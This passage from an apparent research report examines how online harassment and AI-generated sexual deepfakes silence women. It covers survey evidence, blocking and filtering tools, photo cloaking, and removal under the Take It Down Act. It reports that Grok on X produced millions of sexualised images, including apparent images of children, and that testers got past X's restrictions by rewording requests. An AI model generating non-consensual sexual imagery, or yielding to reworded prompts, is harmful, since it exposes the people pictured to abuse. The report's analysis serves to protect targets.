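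The figures come from Google Trends, which measures searches for a term relative to all searches, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than counting them. A term can therefore fall in the index because people search more for other things. The estimate also changed between versions of the paper. Penney cites a fall of 5 per cent, while StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes an early version in which the effect was small and appeared only in the United States. StatsChat was correcting news reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which the data did not support. A modest effect is credible, and it is interesting that it appeared at all in national figures.

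### Wikipedia editors who receive toxic comments

Harassment is directed at a particular person, unlike surveillance, which is a remote threat to most people. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) examines behaviour much closer to harassment. It covers 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors, in the six most active language editions, and compares how editors' activity changed after toxic and ordinary comments. Toxic comments were associated with a short-term loss of between half and two active days per editor, and with a higher risk of leaving the project altogether.

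The choice of comparison only partly solves the visibility problem. It helps because editors tend to receive comments of any kind when they are busy. But a toxic comment often follows a quarrel over an edit, and an editor who loses the quarrel may lose interest even if everyone stays polite, so the true effect of the toxic comment could be smaller than the estimate. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any editors who cut back after reading abuse on someone else's page.

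A loss of one or two days is small for one volunteer but large across a project with so many. We can infer little from this figure about how a person reacts to a fake nude, because an editor can ignore a rude remark on a discussion page, and the remark is unlikely to reach her employer or family.

### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform

Whether a safeguard can restore speech depends partly on why people went quiet. In the classic account by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, one of Penney's starting points, a chilling effect is a form of deterrence in which people avoid even what is lawful because they are unsure what the law forbids and fear punishment. Another legal scholar, Daniel Solove, compares surveillance to pollution because it affects a whole society, making people cautious for fear of exposure, embarrassment or being thought deviant. Penney later developed this second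 idea into his own theory, in which chilling is mainly conformity. People who feel watched or threatened look for signs of what others consider acceptable and adjust their speech and behaviour to match.

If people stay silent because they fear punishment, their silence should grow as the penalty becomes more likely or more severe, and fade once they learn that nobody has been punished. If they stay silent to conform, silence should spread among people who see one another going quiet, and could last long after the danger has passed. People who conform should move towards safe opinions as well as say less.

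Penney thinks the Wikipedia results favour conformity, because there was no sign that anyone had been prosecuted for reading an encyclopedia. That inference is shaky, since readers may fear being put on a watch list, which is a penalty of sorts, and a small chance of a very bad outcome can deter people even if they don't care about norms.

In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) tried to compare different threats directly by asking 1,212 American internet users in March 2014 how they would respond to several hypothetical situations. Seventy-five per cent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online after receiving a legal notice about something they had posted, compared with 62 per cent for government surveillance and 39 per cent for a vaguely worded law against cyberbullying. The personal threat in this comparison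 was legal, similar to a copyright complaint, rather than a threat of violence or exposure.

These are people's predictions about themselves, so they carry less weight than records of behaviour. The ranking is still informative and fits the fear account, since a notice addressed to you makes punishment seem more likely. Another scenario, in which a friend posts about receiving such a notice, gives the conformity account some support. Seventy-six per cent said this would make them more careful about what they said, compared with 81 per cent for a notice of their own. But a friend's notice is also evidence about one's own risk, so fear would explain that result too.

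An experiment could separate the fear and conformity accounts. Researchers would tell some participants that the risk of abuse is lower than they thought, and show others that people like them are still posting. If only the first message restored speech, fear would be the better explanation. The result would matter for official advice to post fewer pictures. If fear is the cause, such advice chills people by making the danger seem greater. But under the conformity account, it can also chill people who know they are in no danger, because it suggests that sensible people do not post.

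The survey also gives a reason not to rely on people's own answers about which account is true. Most respondents were unwilling to contest a mistaken legal notice or unsure whether they would, and 81 per cent of this group gave the cost as a reason. Yet people on low incomes were no less willing to contest one than people on high incomes.

### Isolating the effect of a safeguard

A study of abuse estimates P₀ − P₁, the participation lost to the threat. To find out what the safeguard adds or takes away, a researcher needs four groups: people with and without abuse, each with and without the safeguard. In the invented case of Ms Hale, she posts twenty lessons a month with neither, twelve with the abuse alone, and nine once the school has also advised her to go private. For the fourth group, we can assume that the same advice would have led teachers who had not been attacked to post sixteen.

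| | No advice | Advice to go private |
|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 20 | 16 |
| Abuse | 12 | 9 |

The bottom row shows the effect of the advice on a target, 9 − 12 = −3, which is P₁ − P₂ with its sign reversed. The top row shows the effect on everyone else, 16 − 20 = −4, which a study of victims alone would miss. Since teachers who have not suffered abuse far outnumber those who have in a school, they could account for most of the lost lessons.

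The four figures can also mislead. Abuse reduces the number of lessons posted by eight without the advice (20 − 12) and by seven with it (16 − 9). A study that reported only the difference between these reductions, +1, would make the advice appear to protect teachers' speech from abuse. In a narrow sense it does, but only because teachers who already post less have fewer lessons to withdraw. Teachers would still post more without the advice, whether or not they face abuse.

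Researchers can't ethically expose people to abuse, but they can randomly assign the safeguard. They would first record which participants have already been targets of abuse, then randomise separately among targets and non-targets. If they instead sorted people by abuse that happened after assignment, the safeguard might have prevented some of it, and the targets with the safeguard would no longer be comparable to those without it. A platform could do something similar by introducing a setting in some regions before others.

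The design also needs many participants. With equal groups, detecting a difference between a safeguard's effect on targets and its effect on other people takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. That may be one reason to start with the simpler comparison along the bottom row, which needs only targets.

None of the behavioural studies above has all four groups. Penney's Wikipedia study and Marthews and Tucker's work on Google measured responses to a threat without varying any protection against it. The editor study compares editors who did and did not receive toxic comments, but not editors with and without a safeguard. These studies can therefore show that threats reduce participation, but not whether a privacy setting or advice reduces it further.

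### People who never join and speech that moves

Activity records begin when someone opens an account, so they don't include women who decided not to open one. Women who decide against standing for election are missing in the same way. Researchers can look for these women only in totals, such as the share of eligible people who open accounts or become candidates.

Such effects are hard to detect even when they are serious. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 eligible women in a district would normally stand for the council, and fear of deepfakes stops five of them. The district loses a quarter of these candidacies, although only one woman in 2,000 has changed her behaviour. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 20 up or down by four or five, so nobody could recognise the loss in one district. Across a hundred such districts, the expected loss would be 500 candidacies out of 2,000, far beyond chance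 variation. Researchers would still need comparable districts where women had less to fear, and these would be hard to find because news of deepfakes spreads between districts.

The opposite error occurs when speech moves elsewhere, because it appears lost in a record from one site. Penney acknowledges that he could not tell whether readers found the same information on another website. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, had only 0.4 per cent as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013. That low figure does not rule out a shift, because sensitive searches may be a tiny part of all searches, and people could have moved a tenth of them to DuckDuckGo without visibly changing its share.

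After harassment, people may move their conversations into closed groups and private messages. A woman who used to write twenty public posts a month and now sends twenty messages to friends still writes as often, but strangers can no longer read or answer her, which is most of the loss for a politician or a journalist. Studying only her public account would overstate how much less she says, but counting all her messages together would understate how much less the public hears from her. Ideally, researchers should report the number of posts and the size of the audience separately.

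### When protection leads people to say more

Critics of laws against online harassment often argue that these laws chill lawful speech. Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, argues that they can also free people to speak, because abuse silences its targets and restraining abusers may let those targets take part again. Such a law might still make other people more cautious, so it could increase or reduce the total amount of speech.

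The data for this argument come from the cyberbullying scenario in Penney's survey. Women were less likely than men to say that the law would reduce their sharing of things they had made, such as photographs and blog posts. He measures the link with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. The method takes every pair of respondents who differ both in sex and in their answer, and counts the pairs in which the woman is the more chilled (C) and those in which the man is (D):

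γ = (C − D)/(C + D).

The result was −0.14, so the man was more chilled in 57 per cent of these pairs and the woman in 43 per cent. This is a weak association, and a chi-square test of the same answers was not significant. Men and women did not differ significantly in how the law would affect their speaking and writing.

Penney recognises that the association could mean either that women felt safer and became more willing to share, or that men became less willing while women changed little. Gamma cannot be used to distinguish these readings, because it compares women with men and not with the same women before the law. Overall, 34 per cent of respondents said they would share less and 51 per cent said the law would make no difference. The remaining 15 per cent or so presumably said they would share more, since the scale ran from much less to much more likely. If many of these were women,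 Citron's argument gains some support, but the published percentages are not broken down by sex.

By contrast, a legal notice addressed to the respondent deterred women more than men from speaking, searching and sharing, with gammas of 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09. Women may therefore gain more than men from a protection that spares them personal threats, and lose more from one that lets an abuser send them legal notices.

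Penney's data make Citron's argument plausible, but they come from people's answers about a hypothetical law. A better test would track people's posting in places that adopt such a law and in similar places that do not, with separate results for past targets and for everyone else. The law's wording would also matter. Penney described a vague law with harsh penalties, the kind most likely to frighten lawful speakers. A narrower law might reassure targets just as well while making fewer other people cautious.

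## Blocking, opt-outs and photo protection

Targets of harassment operate blocking, muting and similar tools themselves. They can block an account in seconds, while a law against harassment takes years to pass and longer to enforce. Designers built most of these tools to stop unwanted messages, which they do fairly well. But much of the harm in AI-generated harassment comes from what other people see. If an abuser posts a fake nude of a woman who has blocked him, her colleagues can still see it, and she may not know it is there.

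### Tools that control contact

The main tools differ in how much work they take and in what the target gives up.

| Tool | What the target does | What the abuser can still do | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Finds each account and blocks it | Open another account, or post about her to other people | Sight of his posts, including threats and evidence |
| Mute | Hides an account without its owner noticing | Everything he could do before | Warning of threats |
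| Keyword filter | Lists the words to hide and keeps the list up to date | Misspell words or send pictures | Harmless messages that contain the words |
| Shared blocklist | Subscribes to a list that someone else maintains | Use an account that is not on the list | Contact with people listed by mistake |
| Restricted replies | Chooses who may answer a post | Copy the post and attack her elsewhere | Questions, corrections and support from strangers |
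| Private account | Changes one setting, then approves each follower | Use old copies, or pictures that other people post | New readers, clients and voters |

Blocking puts the target at a disadvantage, because she has to deal with every account and the abuser can open a new one in minutes. It also hides less from him than many people assume, since X changed its block in 2024 so that blocked accounts can still read public posts. If she may want to go to the police, she needs to save the messages and links before she blocks him, which means looking at the abuse again. Muting doesn't alert the abuser, so it gives him nothing to retaliate against. But if he then publishes her address, she will probably find out late.

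*Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of personal moderation on Instagram, points out that simple keyword filters require users to enter every variant of an insult by hand and to anticipate an often overwhelming range of terms. If four letters of a word each have one look-alike symbol, the word has 2⁴ = 16 spellings, so a list of 20 such insults needs 320 entries. Filters can also miss threats that an abuser has asked a language model to rewrite without the obvious words, and faked pictures that contain no text.

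A filter can also hide too much. Caitlin Roper, the activist who campaigned against rape content in video games, could hardly filter the word "rape" without losing messages from her own colleagues. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver et al., 2023) describes this trade-off for personal tools in general. Strict settings remove too much and lax ones too little, so the user has to find the right level, usually by trial and error.

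Shared blocklists save much of this labour, since one volunteer's work can protect thousands of subscribers. But subscribers then depend on the volunteer's judgement. Someone listed by mistake may never learn why a whole community has stopped answering, and subscribers won't notice who is missing. A list also contains only accounts that somebody has already reported, so it offers little protection against an abuser who opens a new account for each attack.

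Restricted replies and private accounts limit the target's reach as well as the abuser's. They can still preserve some speech, since a woman who was about to leave a platform may stay if she can limit who replies to her.

### What users say about doing the work

Many people still want these tools. *Take the Power Back* cites a nationally representative survey of 984 American adults by Jhaver and Zhang, who found that users preferred personal moderation tools to decisions by the platform when content broke social norms. It also cites design research with disabled users, who wanted to configure their own filters for ableist content. That is a good argument for personal control, because people who live with a disability can judge better than a moderator which remarks about it they find abusive.

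But the survey asked the general public about offensive content, and few of those people will have faced a campaign against them. People may also want control without wanting the work that comes with it. Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 24 social media users about three common designs: on-off toggles, word filters and sliders. Some ignored offensive content, some configured their settings, and some became frustrated enough to quit social media. They recognised that the settings take mental effort, and thought platforms and lawmakers share some of the responsibility. A group this small can't show how common each reaction is, but it does show that the same person may want these controls and object to doing all the work themselves.

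Finer controls would fit people's needs better but take longer to set up. According to *Take the Power Back*, how much detail users want is still an open question.

### Grok and the edit button

All these tools deal with other users, so they do nothing about software that a platform itself offers to everyone. This became a problem on X at the end of 2025. X hosts Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around Christmas, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures in users' feeds. Anyone could type in a change and get the altered picture within seconds. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission*, the button was on by default, nobody could opt out, and X did not notify people when someone edited their pictures.

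Users looked for ways around it. Uploading a picture as a GIF kept the button from appearing but reduced the picture's quality. Some artists said they would delete their work or leave, and one user said they would post their cartoons and daily German word on Bluesky, another network, from then on. Some of these people may have stayed. But while X offered no opt-out setting, the only way to protect a new picture completely was not to post it there.

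People then began asking Grok to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies a total of about 23,000. The sampling error for the larger estimate is negligible, at about 30,000 either way, but the estimate for children ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

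The definition of a sexualised image causes more uncertainty than the sampling. It includes images of people in swimwear. Without the prompts or the original pictures, the researchers could not tell how many images showed someone who had not consented, how many Grok had generated without an original picture, or how many began as pictures that were already sexual. Three million is an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of victims is unknown.

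Other counts suggest a similar scale. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimates that at least 1.8 million of the images Grok posted in nine days, or 41 per cent, were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from the week after Christmas. Fifty-three per cent contained people in minimal clothing, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying these percentages gives about 43 per cent, which is close to the newspaper's figure, although the definitions differ.

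On 9 January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The theory was that people who have given their card details are easier to identify. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the deepfake expert Henry Ajder, who objected that abusers can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying them later does not prevent the image from being made. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had turned into explicit images, said many of the accounts that targeted her already had paid verification. She called the change "an undue burden on the victims", who would have to report each case to the police.

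Five days later X announced technical measures to stop all users, including paying ones, from using Grok to edit images of real people into revealing clothing. Quartz reports that testers at The Verge, a technology news site, soon got sexualised edits by slightly rewording their requests. According to Social Media Today, the measures did slow the flow of images on X, so restricting the model helped even though people could still get around the restrictions.

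### A setting that closed one route

In March 2026 users noticed a new option in X's iPhone app to block modifications by Grok. Weatherbed (2026) tested it in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*. To find it, users had to upload a picture, tap a paintbrush symbol and then tap a flag icon. They had to switch it on for each picture, and it was not available for uploads through the website or for pictures already on X.

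The setting stopped other users from tagging Grok in a reply and asking for an edit. Weatherbed could still press and hold on a protected picture, open it in the Grok app and edit it there, even from a free account. Saving the picture and uploading it again also removed the protection. The setting therefore did not do what users would expect from its name. The test covered editing in general, so it does not establish that Grok would have undressed the person in the picture.

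Uploading the picture again worked because whoever uploads a file controls the setting, even if someone else is pictured. Ms Hale, the teacher in the invented case, could not have used it on the portrait her school published, and her former colleague would have had no reason to turn it on for his copy. Protecting the person pictured would require recognising her face or the image across accounts, which raises its own privacy problems.

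Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* welcomed the setting as a small step but called it a token gesture. Social Media Today was more positive, and suggested that the setting might reduce X's penalties by millions of dollars if the company could show regulators that users had a choice. If regulators accepted that argument, a company could reduce its liability by giving users a task that most of them would not know they had.

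In June 2026, however, Canada's privacy commissioner announced that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*). BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that the commissioner considered X still in violation and asked for stronger powers to make xAI comply. Social Media Today reports that a Wired magazine investigation that month found Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes.

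Other cases remain open. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the focus of its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to the company's duties on illegal content, without reaching a finding. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the European Commission's investigation as undecided in early December and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. It is unclear whether X has extended the setting since March.

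### Remembering a setting 300 times

Even a per-picture setting that worked perfectly would protect people badly if they had to switch it on themselves. Suppose a woman uploads 300 photographs and remembers the setting 95 per cent of the time. On average she leaves 300 × 0.05 = 15 photographs open. If each lapse is independent of the others, the chance that she leaves none open is

0.95³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000002,

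or about 2 in 10 million. An abuser needs only one. To have an even chance of leaving no gap, she would have to remember 99.77 per cent of the time, which allows about one lapse in 430 uploads.

Real lapses tend to cluster, which raises her chance of protecting every photograph. If she uploads the photographs in 30 albums of ten, and remembers or forgets the setting for each album as a whole, that chance rises to 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. She still leaves 15 photographs open on average. If all 300 were on X before the setting existed, remembering the setting does not help, because the option did not appear on older pictures.

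One setting for the whole account would replace 300 decisions with one. Protection by default would require none, and if she forgot about a holiday picture, strangers still couldn't edit it until she allowed it.

### Photo cloaking

Settings on X have no effect once someone saves the photo. Photo cloaking, also called image immunisation, is an attempt to build protection into the picture itself. The owner adds an alteration that is too small for people to notice but spoils the result when someone edits the picture with AI. The best-known method is PhotoGuard, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2023.

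PhotoGuard relies on a weakness of image editors, whose output can change drastically after tiny changes in the input. Let x be the photograph, δ the alteration, f the editor and y a useless target picture, such as a plain grey square. PhotoGuard looks for the alteration that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − y‖², with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

The computer runs the editor on the photograph and works out which way to nudge each pixel value to bring the output closer to the grey square. It nudges them all slightly, cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats this many times. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, no value moves by more than a twentieth of the full range. An abuser who then asks the editor to remove the clothes should get a smeared or grey picture.

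This takes a lot of computing, because every step runs through the whole editor. Many editors begin with an encoder, which compresses the picture into a smaller set of numbers that the rest of the program works on. One version of PhotoGuard saves computing by attacking only the encoder, but *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) describes its protection as limited. *SPIN* (2026) saves computing by estimating the finished edit from one intermediate step. It also searches for an alteration that works across many small random variations, since the owner can't know what an abuser will type.

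The owner has to do all this work before any abuse occurs. As *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) explains, she must treat each photograph before she shares it. She also has to know that the tool exists and accept some loss of quality. *DIA* (2025) found that PhotoGuard leaves a uniform scale-like pattern at the strength it tested, although some newer methods leave marks that are much harder to see. The cloak also interferes with edits she may want, such as a friend removing a lamp post from the background.

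### How long a cloak lasts

Ordinary handling of a photograph can weaken a cloak. Phone photographs have many millions of pixels, and image editors usually shrink them first, to 512 by 512 pixels in some older systems and about a million pixels in newer ones. Shrinking a photograph from 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to 512 by 512 averages each block of 64 pixels into one. If the cloak altered each pixel independently, the averaging would leave only about an eighth of the alterations' strength.

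*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* found that resizing discards most of a protective alteration computed at a photograph's original size. An alteration computed for one size works only within a narrow range of sizes. Averaging over many sizes during the computation helps with moderate reductions but not with the largest or smallest.

*DIA* reports a better result, with its method losing only a little of its effect after compression, after cropping and resizing, and after processing by a program designed to remove this kind of protection. The two findings may be compatible, because resizing a picture from a research collection can be a much milder test than shrinking a full-size phone photo. Someone deciding whether to trust a cloak needs results from the harder test, since she will be uploading pictures from her phone.

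A more serious weakness is that an owner must choose which editor to defend against, while an abuser can try different editors until one works. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* notes that protection against one model often fails against models with a different design. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested existing methods against commercial editors whose inner workings are secret, and found the methods ineffective.

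*MIRAGE* instead aims for "false moderation", altering a harmless photograph so that an editing tool's own safety system rejects it. This is ingenious, but it depends on the company running a safety filter, and the makers of nudifying apps have no reason to run one.

An abuser who has saved a picture can also wait for a better image editor, and the owner cannot change his copy in the meantime. In computer security research, a defender can usually update her software after a new attack, but the owner of a photograph would have to recall every copy.

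Photographs already online have no cloak, and many were posted by somebody else. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a Wisconsin woman who alleges that someone used Grok to make explicit images from a photograph of her middle school graduation, when she was 14. A group in Tennessee is suing over images made from school photographs. xAI denies responsibility and says that users generated the images. If the Wisconsin plaintiff is now an adult, her photograph is at least four years old and predates PhotoGuard, so being careful with her own uploads in 2026 would not have protected it.

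### Personal control when the default is off

There is still a serious case for tools that people operate themselves. They are fast, because a block takes effect without a moderator, a form or a judge. They let people who disagree about what is abusive set their own limits. They also avoid giving a company or government the power to decide for everyone, because a filter on one woman's account leaves the sender free to speak to anyone else.

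This case is convincing for blocking and filtering. The person who chooses the setting also lives with the result, and she can see whether her messages have improved. It is reasonable for a filter to be off by default, since otherwise the platform would choose which messages she misses.

Image editing is different, because the setting controls what strangers may do with her picture. A second example is Muse Image, an image generator from Instagram's owner, Meta, which in July 2026 let people make pictures by mentioning a public Instagram account. *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* (Dent, 2026) reports that Meta had opted in every public account automatically. *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta's AI Image Tool* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some users said the setting switched itself back on after they had opted out.

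Users, the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA protested, according to Lindsay's *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (2026). Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, less than a week after launching Muse Image, according to AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). In a statement quoted in AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026), the company said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content. The withdrawal protected every public account at once, including those of people who had never heard of the opt-out.

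The arguments for personal control are much weaker when the protection is off by default. Speed is no advantage if the setting arrives more than two months after the edit button, as it did on X. Autonomy is a reason to ask people before strangers edit their pictures, and an opt-out that few of them know about does this poorly. The worry about a central censor is also weaker, because a company that declines to offer an edit button for someone's photograph has not deleted anyone's speech.

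The best argument for leaving protection off by default is that most people may not mind strangers editing their photographs. Suppose 30 per cent of users object, and only a third of users who dislike a setting ever change it. If editing is allowed by default, 20 per cent of all users stay exposed against their wishes. If protection is the default, about 47 per cent stay protected although they would have been happy to allow edits. The permissive default therefore leaves fewer people with a setting they don't want.

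The two mistakes are far from equally harmful, though. The protective default does less harm overall if exposing one unwilling person is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as protecting one who would not have minded. Most people who are exposed will never be targeted, which lowers the average harm of exposure. But a woman can lose her job over a fake nude, while someone who would have allowed edits loses almost nothing when a stranger has to ask first, so the protective default does less harm overall unless abuse is extremely rare.

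Satire is a harder problem, because a politician could use the same setting to block mocking edits. A platform might allow some edits of public figures without permission while still blocking any edit that undresses someone. A protective default on X also wouldn't help once an abuser has saved a woman's picture and opened it in a nudifying app, where her X settings don't apply.

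## Reporting and removal

Once an abuser has posted a fake, the target's main remedy is notice and removal, in which a platform takes content down after someone files a valid request. She can use it even if she took no precautions, and without knowing who the abuser is or which app he used. But the platform usually does nothing until she asks, and she has to ask again for each new picture and each new site.

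### The steps of a request

| Step | What the target does | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Hears of the picture from someone else, or finds it by searching for her own name | Shock, time, and money if she pays a monitoring service |
| Documentation | Opens each copy and saves the picture, the link and the date | Repeated exposure to the abuse |
| Proof | Shows that she is the person pictured and states that she did not consent | Private data, sometimes an identity document |
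| Filing | Finds the right form on each site and describes the picture | Time, and more exposure |
| Waiting | Checks whether the copy has gone, and complains if it has not | Attention, while other people can still see the picture |
| Search for copies | Starts again on the next site | All of the above |

Many targets learn of a picture only after the abuser's audience has seen it. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes women who find out through a casual search, from friends or even from strangers.

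A woman can prove her identity with a passport, but no document records that she never consented to an image. X has explicitly allowed consensual adult content since 2024, so a moderator there can't treat nudity alone as a violation. Knowing that an image is fake should make the decision simpler, since its subject never posed for it, but the moderator may not be able to tell.

Reports used to be difficult to file, even on large platforms. For *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021), a legal expert looked for the reporting route on 45 platforms, including pornographic sites and forums. Only 24 let users report a specific picture or video, and only seven of those had an option that named this kind of abuse. Some routes took six steps, and some required the victim to write her own account of the crime. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*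 (2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers who were only pretending to be victims still froze in front of the empty text box when they tried to file such reports.

*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), based on interviews with 13 victims who had reported intimate images to platforms, calls the reporting processes hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan and Jo, 2026) also found the current systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

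A woman who looks for help may also encounter companies that try to profit from her situation. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* cites a Cornell Tech student's review, which found that advertisements for paid services can push the platforms' free forms down the search results. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the operator of a paid service for victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The FTC (2026) alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities.

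### Fifty fake nudes on X

In 2024 Li and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, tested whether the choice of reporting form affects the outcome. They generated nude pictures of five invented women and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched no real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for 50 posts in total.

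The researchers then posed as the women and asked X to remove the pictures. They reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. They reported the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law under which platforms promptly remove copied works when the owner sends a valid notice.

X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours. The fastest removal took about 13 hours and the average was just over 20. In the nudity group, X removed none of the 25 within three weeks and did not respond to the reports. X temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and took no action against the five in the nudity group.

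X deleted all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 results in each group are better counted as five decisions, one per woman. That gives five successes in the copyright group and five failures in the nudity group. If the form made no difference, the chance of all five successes falling in the copyright group would be 1 in 252, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The audit is weaker evidence that nudity reports always failed. Even if X accepted 45 per cent of such reports, five independent decisions would all be refusals about one time in 20.

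*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead author's explanation that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own stated policies. That is probably the main reason, but the reports also differed in other ways. The copyright notices included a link to the original picture and a longer legal statement, which the researchers added after X asked for more information in a trial run. A moderator could act on these notices without judging whether anyone had consented. The nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman does not have, so doubts about identity may have contributed to the failures. The posts also averaged only eight views, and X may act faster on pictures that many people see.

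The audit predates the current American removal duty by nearly two years, when federal removal law covered only the copyright reports. The results show how X treated victims when it was free to ignore their other reports, and don't measure its removal rate today.

### What the copyright route costs

Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman can use a DMCA notice against a stolen selfie but not against a picture her former partner took. She may also have a claim over a fake if the abuser made it by altering her selfie. Ms Hale, the teacher in the invented case, probably has no claim, because the school or its photographer would own the portrait. The sender of a DMCA notice must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, so a target who doesn't own the picture would need the owner's authorisation to file one.

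The two forms also asked for different private data:

| Information | Copyright form | Nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Full name and email address | Yes | Yes |
| Street address | Yes | No |
| Official identification | No | Yes |
| Link to the original picture | Yes | No |

X forwarded the complete copyright report to the account that had posted the picture, so the route that worked would have given an abuser his target's name, email address and home address. A woman hiding from a violent ex-partner might reasonably prefer to leave the picture online. She can pay a service to file for her, but Li and colleagues note that many victims can't afford one.

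### The 48-hour duty

The Take It Down Act gives American victims a way to seek removal of images without relying on copyright. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which the FTC (2026) has enforced since 19 May 2026. The Act covers real and AI-generated intimate images on sites and apps that host users' content, including social media and messaging. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University notes in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that internet providers, email services and sites that mostly publish their own material are exempt.

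According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request has four parts:

- the signature of the person pictured, or of someone she has authorised
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual
- contact details.

This is less than either of X's forms required in 2024, since the list includes no street address, identity document or proof of ownership. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC (2026) warns businesses of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation and suggests giving each request a number so that victims can track it.

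The 48 hours start when the platform receives the request, which may be long after the picture appeared. If a friend tells a woman about a fake on the third day and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the picture stays up for about five days. Li and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. The deadline is still a large improvement on three weeks of silence, and it limits how long new people can come across the picture.

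If the platform misses the deadline, the target has to notice and complain. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs her to a government website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov. Li told Hindi that the law does not change the burden on survivors. A relative, lawyer or charity can file as her authorised agent, which spares her some of the work. Pfefferkorn expects companies that act as agents to become a growth industry. Targets who used them would pay for help instead of spending some of the time themselves.

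### Enforcement and compliance since May

Before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 20 May it warned 12 more businesses, which Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance* identifies as nudification websites. The FTC told these sites that they appeared to have no removal procedure, but said the letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. Even if the sites comply, a target will use the new removal form only if she knows that the site is showing her picture.

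According to Orrick, letters of this kind were the FTC's main public action against platforms up to mid-June. The October lawsuit over the sextortion service was not brought under the Act's removal duty. Companies may still have responded to the threat of penalties. Indicator checked 16 platforms for reporting forms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found some way to report fake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option to report content under the Act. Bluesky required users to log in before reporting anything, which is awkward for a target without an account.

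Forms seem easier to find than in 2021, but the two reviews aren't directly comparable because De Angeli and colleagues also looked at obscure pornographic sites. Indicator checked whether forms existed but did not test what happened after someone filed one. Repeating the Michigan audit under the new law would show whether the forms lead to removal. Researchers could also record how long each request takes to file, so that the audit measures the burden on targets as well as the platforms' speed.

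The Act does not require platforms to publish statistics, but Pfefferkorn has asked them to report, by the end of 2026, how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how quickly they act and how often they restore a picture. The number of complaints to the FTC would be a poor substitute, because a fall could mean either that platforms had become faster or that targets had stopped complaining.

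Some sites may ignore removal requests altogether. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes a website that appears to honour neither copyright nor Take It Down requests and to offer no removal procedure. Indicator reports that many fakes circulate as disappearing messages in private groups, where the target can't find them.

### How hash matching finds copies

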